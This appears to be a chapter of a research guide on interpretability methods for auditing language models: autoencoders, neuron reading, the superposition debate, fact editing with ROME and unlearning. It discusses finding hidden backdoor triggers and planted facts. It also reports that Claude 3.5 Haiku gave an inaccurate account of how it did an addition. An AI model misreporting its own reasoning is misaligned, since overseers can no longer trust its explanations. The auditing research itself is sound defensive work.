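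Dictionaries can also help an auditor compare a model before and after training. An autoencoder trained only on the earlier model may have no latent for something the later one has learned, and two separately trained autoencoders may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. A crosscoder trained on both models avoids these problems, but some latents that seemed to belong to only one model turned out to be products of the crosscoder's training objective. With a revised objective, the crosscoder still picked out the expected difference in behaviour. Before reporting a new feature, an auditor should suppress it in the later model and check whether the behaviour moves back towards that of the earlier one.

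If features are spread over many neurons, checking neurons one at a time is unreliable. A dangerous feature might change each of 500 neurons only slightly, and a neuron that looks harmless in one context might contribute to something else in another. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to current models, since some argued in 2026 that most neurons are readable.

The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is a more serious gap. Suppose a hidden trigger activates a feature on one token in a million. Even if that feature made up half the activation's squared length on those tokens, omitting it would add only about 0.00005% of the activations' average squared length to the reconstruction loss. A training set of 500 million tokens would include about 500 examples, or none if it were ordinary text that never contains the trigger. Adding transcripts of the suspicious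 behaviour to the training data makes the autoencoder more likely to learn the feature, but the auditor must already have such transcripts.

An auditor can check whether the missing part matters on a particular prompt by replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, at every token, and seeing whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the latents at that layer carry enough information to produce it. If it disappears while the model still handles similar harmless prompts normally, the behaviour probably depends on something in the error, in which case no list of active latents will explain it. If the model does badly on both kinds of prompt, the reconstruction is too poor for the test to be conclusive.

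## Reading single neurons instead of learned features

An auditor who studies a model through a sparse autoencoder cannot be sure what the autoencoder left out. Reading the model's own neurons avoids this problem inside the MLPs, because each MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add. By 2023 most researchers had abandoned neurons for learned features. In 2025 and 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them easier to interpret than the superposition view had implied.

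### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Some neurons responded to inputs that seemed to have nothing in common. The best-known one, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models were also hard to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer transformer in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an automated interpretability project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

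*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons. Explanations of a neuron changed depending on which dataset the examples came from. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so the same vector might mean different things at different depths. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

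Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a model stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. The evidence was already mixed in 2023, when *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of the Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues, found seemingly dedicated neurons in middle layers and signs of superposition in early ones.

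### Circuits made of neurons

Part of the trouble was what researchers counted as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier circuit studies compared autoencoder latents with the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons, which are the hidden units. The MLP applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes these units special, whereas the axes of the output vector are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. In tests of subject-verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of output entries. This may be why Marks and colleagues needed so many more neurons than latents on the same kind of test.

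Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which took ten backward passes in their setup. They replaced it with RelP, which takes one. RelP treats each non-linear step as linear, based on its values for that prompt, then multiplies the neuron's activation by its gradient. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two numbers. If the gate gives 4 and the input gives 3, the product is 12. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 12 to each, a total of 24, so RelP halves the gradient and credits 6 to each.

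With both changes, about 200 neurons matched the autoencoder circuits, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. The method also found small circuits without contrast prompts. This would help an auditor who has a transcript of an incident but does not know which detail of the prompt to change.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with high importance scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in a different model. Rescaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. In a test of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital"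 neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons behave as described. But the researchers chose the 23 by hand, and the neat diagram leaves out the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because on the agreement tests a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

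### How to read a neuron

Current studies use different versions of the following procedure.

1. Separate positive from negative activations. A gated neuron can add its output vector w or subtract it, so researchers treat each sign, called a pole, as its own unit. Record the gate's sign too, since a neuron can still contribute when its gate is nearly closed.
2. Collect passages that activate the pole strongly. A common cutoff is the 97th percentile for positive activations and the 3rd for negative ones. Keep a sample of weaker activations for comparison.
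3. Read what the neuron writes by applying a lens, such as the J-lens, to w for the positive pole and to −w for the negative one.
4. Find out which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group the passages by these connections instead of by topic.
5. Write a short description that covers both the trigger and the effect, and test it on new text by predicting where the neuron will activate and how strongly.
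6. Ablate or rescale the neuron on prompts where it is strongly active, and check that the output changes as the description implies.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in passages about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in passages about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron, and not at its output, would probably call it polysemantic, since the automatic description of its triggers does not mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds −w, and an auditor who read only w would get the effect backwards.

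### One main job for most neurons

The boldest claim about neurons comes from Nick Cammarata, who earlier helped make the case against them by co-discovering some of the classic evidence for superposition in image models and starting the OpenAI project that found so few interpretable neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

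On this account, most of the remaining mixtures arise because a neuron begins to respond to related things as training continues. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata also reinterprets the vision examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog-detecting neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read, but Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination.

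Retraining InceptionV1 gave stronger evidence. The original network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons became more general, with one for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. The superposition view would predict that a network short of neurons combines unrelated things in one neuron, but the smaller versions did not do this.

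These results come from image classifiers, where other work suggests the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its outdated architecture might also explain this result, but testing that would require retraining the network.

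### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested the idea on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

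If the intact model's loss is 2, that percentage is a rise of 0.058. Under Bushnaq's example conversion from loss to compute, this would be like losing about half of the training compute. That is still less than the 90% lost with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced only one layer.

The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, and even a neuron with a clear main role could have a rare second one, as with a Colorado neuron that also had a role related to tornadoes.

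AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three main ways.

*Detection.* A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is an easy test because the other passages are random. Suppose the judge is 95% accurate on both kinds of passage, and 1 passage in 100 activates the neuron. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

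In the simulation test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where it is strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron caused, where 100% is the most the test could restore. This test is much more demanding because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

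In input synthesis, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that fit the original passages only by luck would be unlikely to produce such text.

### What neurons write

If a neuron mixed several features, its output vector should often push the model towards several unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the J-lens to read what neurons contributed in a sample of cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. At that rate, two or three of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would mix concepts, and an auditor could check those by hand.

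The J-lens misses anything that isn't close to a single token, so a neuron that adds both "John" and something about sentence structure could seem to have only one function.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This simplifies an audit, because if the meaning changed at every layer, an auditor would need a separate way to read each one, as the tuned lens provides. The result also fits with models' tolerance of swapped middle layers, since an update that means the same thing at several depths can come a little early or late. Although many neurons are involved in recalling a fact, Shone and Dunlap found that they generally represent concepts related to it.

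A stable direction may still have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered models towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but adding them together steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so neurons may rarely have them. But a neuron's output varies in strength and combines with the outputs of other neurons, so an auditor should test its effect at more than one strength.

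### How many neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

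| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of active neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons rose from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number of active neurons rose about twentyfold. That number matters more than the share because an auditor has to understand the active neurons, however many others are silent. Part of the increase may come from the test. Larger models have lower losses, so the 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss. If the smallest model's loss were 3 and the largest's were 2, the allowed rises would be 0.087 and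 0.058. That difference seems too small to explain a twentyfold increase.

inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of the model alone. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and the test did not remove any of its neurons. Once those neurons count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12%. The model is still sparse, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

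The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

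### What counts as one job

The 90% figure also depends on where the researcher sets the activation threshold. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it has one job or several related ones depends on how many of those weaker activations are counted. The researcher also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata says the number is only a rough guide and argues that the reason things share a neuron matters more. For an auditor this is mostly right, because a neuron for the *Titanic* and other voyages is easy to understand however we count its jobs. It would be a problem if the weak activations included something unrelated and dangerous. inneratom-ai has announced a study to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons, but had not published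 it by 28 November 2026.

The choice of text matters as much as the threshold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text are not enough. The post suggests testing them on several other kinds:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
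- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents that developers train models to follow
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Percentile cutoffs make the choice of text even more important. If a neuron mainly responds to a rare trigger that the sample does not contain, its "strongest" activations will be weak responses to something else. The resulting description could pass a detection test on similar text and still miss what the neuron mainly responds to.

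Weak activations may also matter together. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add a vector of length 0.1. Their sum has a length of about 3.2 if the vectors point in random directions, but 100 if they all point the same way. The small average rise in loss shows that such combinations are not important on most tokens, but they could still matter on the rare prompts that interest an auditor. An auditor can test for this, as with autoencoder reconstructions, by keeping only the strongest activations on the suspicious prompts and checking whether the behaviour persists.

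### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

These objections concern how far we can trust descriptions of neurons, which is a separate question from whether neurons are in superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that transformers working near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, and gives four reasons.

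One is noise. Overlapping features already cause small errors when a layer reads the stream, and MLPs that also stored overlapping features would add more. Fifty independent errors of 0.1, one for each layer of a large model, add up to about 0.7, which is large compared with a signal of 1. A model could use some of its neurons to remove the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worth doing.

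Another reason is that the stream must compress much more. It carries the output of every earlier layer, while an MLP only does one layer's work. In a small model with four layers, a 768-dimensional stream and 3,072 neurons per layer, 16 neurons write to the stream per dimension.

Her remaining reason comes from an experiment on a model with exactly those dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper that Linsefors co-wrote, split the model's weights into simple pieces. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of pieces, plus a small remainder:

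W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. A second network estimates how much each piece matters on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then fully or partly ablates the pieces estimated not to matter, in many combinations, including some chosen to do as much damage as possible. The goal is to keep the model's output nearly unchanged under these ablations while having as few pieces as possible matter on any token.

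This makes it hard for the method to produce features that are too narrow. If it split one mechanism into 50 special cases, the 49 not needed on a given token would sometimes stay on and make the output wrong.

The researchers allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the model used 9,972 of them, about 205 on each token. Those 9,972 pieces cover both the attention matrices and the MLPs, but the MLPs alone have 12,288 neurons. The limit was high enough for the method to find more separate computations than neurons in the MLPs, if the MLPs carried out that many. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 pieces in use belonged to attention, which leaves about 460 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

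The evidence is limited because the model has only 67 million parameters and the pieces do not reproduce it very well. With all the pieces switched on, the reconstruction performed like a model trained with 82% of the original compute. When the researchers ablated the supposedly unimportant pieces, that fell to between 8% and 27%, depending on the ablation method. A long enough search found combinations of ablations that ruined the predictions completely. The method may therefore have missed some of the computation, and the true number of pieces could be higher.

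The low count counts against superposition in the MLPs, and it may also count against the neuron as the basic unit. If about 460 pieces describe an MLP with 3,072 neurons, either many neurons do very little or many pieces involve several neurons at once. In the second case there would be no superposition, but the natural unit would be a group of neurons.

### How much of the superposition view survives

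The new work seriously weakens the claim that MLP neurons are arbitrary mixtures of unrelated features. Most neurons have a describable role when they activate strongly, their outputs rarely combine unrelated concepts, and circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder latents. Each of these results would be surprising if the superposition view were right about MLPs. It is still unclear what weak activations do. The early layers also deserve more scrutiny, because Gurnee and colleagues found the clearest signs of superposition there.

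The claim about the residual stream still holds. In August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still described neurons as polysemantic, but the problem they studied would remain even if every neuron represented a single concept. Neurons communicate through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Two neurons that are never active together can therefore have a strong connection in the weights, because one happens to write along a direction that the other reads. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections between learned features went unused over millions of tokens. An auditor who finds a strong connection in the weights has to check that both neurons or features are active on a real prompt before treating the connection as part of a circuit.

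### What an auditor gains

The main practical advantage of reading neurons is that auditors don't have to train a second network, so the units they study don't depend on its training run. They can start on a new model by running text through it and recording the neurons' activations. Automatic descriptions of neurons exist for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Neurons also make it easier to compare versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so an auditor can check whether the triggers or output of, say, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 have changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

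In a large model, though, hundreds of thousands of neurons may be active on each token, so the auditor will need importance scores to choose a few hundred and a way to group them. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, and Arora and colleagues' method, like the original attribution graphs, cannot explain why an attention head attended to a particular token.

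## Treating feed-forward layers as a lookup table: finding, editing and removing facts

On the lookup view, neurons work like entries in a table, and much of a model's behaviour comes from adding up what the matching entries return. If models store facts this way, an auditor might be able to search the weights for a dangerous fact, or check that a developer has deleted it. But if each entry covers only a few inputs, good behaviour on tested prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour on untested ones.

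### An MLP as a sum of entries

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write an MLP's output for an input x as a sum with one term for each neuron (leaving out constant terms):

MLP(x) = Σ φ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the neuron's input vector (its key), vᵢ is its output vector (its value), and φ is the MLP's non-linear function, so φ(kᵢ · x) is the neuron's activation.

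Suppose an MLP has three entries. Their keys respond to France, to Spain and to the idea of a capital city, and their values add these amounts to the logits of five tokens:

| Entry | "French" | "Spanish" | "city" | "Paris" | "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Capital city | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum for "the capital of France" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

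A question about the capital of France activates the first and third entries, each with strength 1. Neither entry alone ranks "Paris" first, but their sum does. A question about the capital of Spain activates a different pair, whose sum gives "Madrid". Deleting the MLP's entry for capital cities, which both pairs include, spoils both answers. In an ordinary table, each question would return the one entry that matched it exactly, so deleting that entry would remove only one answer.

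A layer can also come close to being an ordinary table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that stores which token follows which in a single matrix:

W = Σ log π(u|v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of tokens u and v

π(u|v) is the probability that u follows v, w_E(v) is the embedding of v, and w_U(u) is the vector that the unembedding reads as u. If the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, multiplying W by w_E(v) cancels every term except those for v. The logits are then the stored log-probabilities, and softmax turns them back into the probabilities. Real embeddings overlap slightly, so some of the entries for other tokens leak in.

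Geva and colleagues' sum is an identity that holds for any MLP, even one with random weights, so none of this is evidence that trained models work as tables. The lookup view becomes testable only with the added claim that the keys match recognisable patterns and the values encode suitable continuations.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues tested both parts of this claim on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that at least three of the passages shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and 65–80% of the passages fitted some pattern. Patterns in the first nine layers mostly concerned wording, and those in the last seven mostly concerned meaning.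 For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes.

Only one person annotated each key, and only from its strongest activations, so the study leaves open what weaker activations do.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues decoded each value with the unembedding and checked whether its top token matched the next token in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. The test is strict, since a passage can have many reasonable continuations. Values in early layers may also supply information to later layers instead of predicting a token.

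On 4,000 new passages, 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 entries were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every entry, as with "Paris" in the example. When an entry agreed with the layer, the token was often a common word such as "the", or the text was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single entries may store only very common patterns whole.

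Their results also support the refinement view. When an MLP changed the model's top prediction, the new prediction was usually a token that neither the MLP nor the incoming residual stream had ranked first.

Later studies have found more entries with narrow keys. Voita and colleagues reported in 2023 that many neurons in the early layers of the OPT models respond only to particular tokens or short word sequences. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text with neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write. These detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

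### How much behaviour narrow rules can explain

In 2024 Timothy Nguyen compared small transformers with rules based on how often short word sequences occur in the training data. The best rule for each context gave the same top token as the model 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, so the figures show that some simple rule usually fits, but not that the model uses it or that anyone could have chosen it in advance.

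Arithmetic is a better test because there is a general procedure the model could have learned. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a procedure in several models, including Llama 3 8B. It found a small set of neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Together these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. Ablating the neurons whose rules applied to a given sum reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of other important neurons.

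Such rules can cover far more cases than there are rules. Suppose 20 neurons each promote the ten numbers in one range (0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 199), and ten others each promote every number with a particular last digit. If the sum is 157, the range neuron adds 1 to the logits of 150 to 159, and the digit neuron adds 1 to those of 7, 17, 27 and so on, so only 157 gets both. These 30 neurons can pick out any of 200 answers, including ones that never appeared in training.

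Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer, and another used what looked like a memorised result for 6 and 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

Some recent designs include an explicit lookup table. DeepSeek's Engram, described in January 2026, uses the last two or three tokens to fetch a stored vector from a large table. The model then computes how much of that vector to add to the residual stream. Google's Gemma 3n (2025) has a separate table of token embeddings for each layer.

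DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with an ordinary model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored higher on reasoning tests as well as knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributes to early layers no longer having to reconstruct common phrases. When the researchers switched off the trained model's lookup table, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual knowledge tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This shows that a model with a lookup table will store facts in it, but it is only indirect evidence that an ordinary model stores facts in its MLPs.

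Explicit tables should be easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor who suspects a trigger phrase can calculate exactly which vectors the model looks up for it. In Engram, however, several phrases may share one slot.

### What a table cannot explain

Some networks learn a procedure that gives correct answers on inputs absent from their training data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got only the training pairs right, as a lookup table would, but after much longer training it also got nearly all the others right.

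They found that the network represents each number a as waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines two numbers with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up waves of several frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

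Language models also handle inputs too varied to store. There are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, yet induction heads can continue a random sequence when it repeats. This is evidence against a pure table, which needs a separate entry for each input, but it is consistent with a model whose attention heads carry out general procedures while its MLPs supply stored associations. The number of different inputs each entry serves is what matters to an auditor, and it probably varies from one behaviour to another.

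### Tracing and editing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for finding and changing a stored fact. The method uses *causal tracing* to look for where a fact enters the computation, then *ROME* to edit one MLP there.

1. Write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in the city of" and "Paris". Check that the model completes the prompt correctly.
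2. Run the prompt and save the state at every layer and token.
3. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that the right answer becomes unlikely.
4. Keep the noise, restore one saved state at a time, and record how much of the answer's probability returns. If noise lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, that state recovers half the loss.
5. Choose a layer where restoration works well. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.
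6. Record the activations of that layer's neurons at that token as a vector k\*. Then search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer.
7. Change the MLP's second matrix so that k\* produces v\*.
8. Test the edited model on rephrasings of the fact, on facts about similar subjects, and on ordinary text.

ROME treats the activations of the whole layer as one key, whereas Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as having its own key. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer has infinitely many entries on ROME's reading but a fixed number on the other.

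If W is the second matrix, the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which activations are common in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the effect of the edit on them. When the edited matrix multiplies k\*, the fraction becomes 1, so the output is exactly v\*. For any other activation vector k, the output shifts by the same change, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

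(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

If C is the identity matrix, and k has the same length as k\* and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, then k receives 10% of the edit. An edit about the Eiffel Tower can therefore also affect the facts the model recalls about other subjects that produce similar activations.

A denominator close to zero makes the update enormous. Benz and colleagues reproduced a known case in GPT-2 XL, which occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Editing "China is located on the continent of" to end in "Antarctica" raised the model's perplexity about 50-fold. Two other edits, one with a longer subject and one with the subject in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage. An auditor should therefore also check a supposedly local edit on unrelated text.

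### The traced layer is not the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. They edited facts at many layers, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the tracing effect at that layer. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but knowing where tracing had located a particular fact barely helped predict whether the edit would work.

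The structure of the residual stream helps explain this. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". An edit at layer 8 that adds 5 to the logit for "Rome" will change the answer even though layer 16 still adds its 3, provided that the layers in between don't alter the addition. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen layer can override the fact, but doesn't show that the layer stored it.

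Tracing may also locate the same fact in different places when the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on how they phrased the prompt. They traced the Space Needle's location in Seattle to layer 18 with one phrasing and layer 14 with another. They present these as individual cases rather than a statistical test, but the variation is still a reason to trace a fact with several phrasings.

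A model can also process an edited fact differently from one it learned in training. When Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the logit lens first showed a word related to South Africa at layer 39. After they edited the birthplace to Germany at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. The edit seems to have pushed the answer directly towards "Germany" instead of changing the information the model normally uses to reach it. Perhaps an auditor could spot planted facts by how early the answer appears, but one example is not enough to establish that.

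### How models recall a fact

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport from a two-token name. Adding up evidence from the two tokens cannot always give the right answer. Suppose Ann Reed and Sue Cole play basketball, while Ann Cole and Sue Reed play baseball. If each token has a fixed score, and a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball, then Ann + Reed and Sue + Cole must both be positive, so the four scores have a positive sum. But Ann + Cole and Sue + Reed must both be negative, so the same four scores have a negative sum, which is a contradiction. To get all four athletes right, the model needs a non-linear step that responds to the combination of tokens.

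The team found that the early MLPs perform this step at the last token of the name. After those layers, a linear probe could read the sport from the residual stream, and later attention heads moved it to the position where the model gives its answer. This process resembles a lookup, but the team could not work out how the task was distributed across neurons, and found no simple scheme such as one neuron for each athlete.

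In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap report more success in reading what the neurons write, which is mostly related to the fact. They also found that models recall a fact through several paths. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact for 15 of the 18 facts tested, and the probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more.

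In one example, Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The remaining entries still favoured an author from the right region, such as Borges. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of models' false statements arise this way, when one piece of knowledge is missing and the rest point to a plausible substitute.

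These results fit a table in which each fact depends on dozens or hundreds of entries, many of which probably serve related facts too. That is between a strict table, with one entry for each fact, and a network in which each fact depends on thousands of shared neurons, where the lookup view would fail. An auditor can read such entries, but should not expect to delete one fact cleanly by removing them. The neuron that writes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and an author of a Gospel shows that harmless and dangerous knowledge can share parts.

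The DeepMind team's failure and Shone and Dunlap's success are compatible because knowing what a neuron writes is easier than explaining how a large group of keys together recognises a particular name. An auditor looking for a trigger needs that explanation.

### Has the knowledge gone, or is it only hidden?

Developers use *unlearning* to make a trained model lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and usually check the result by testing the model on that subject. A drop from 70% to 25% on four-choice questions, about what guessing would produce, doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The model may still have it but be unable to use it to choose the right letter. A score well below 25% would be more suspicious, since a model can't reliably avoid the right answers without some information about what they are.

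A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, even when nobody has tried to make the model forget it. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports a study by Google Research and the Technion. It found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning.

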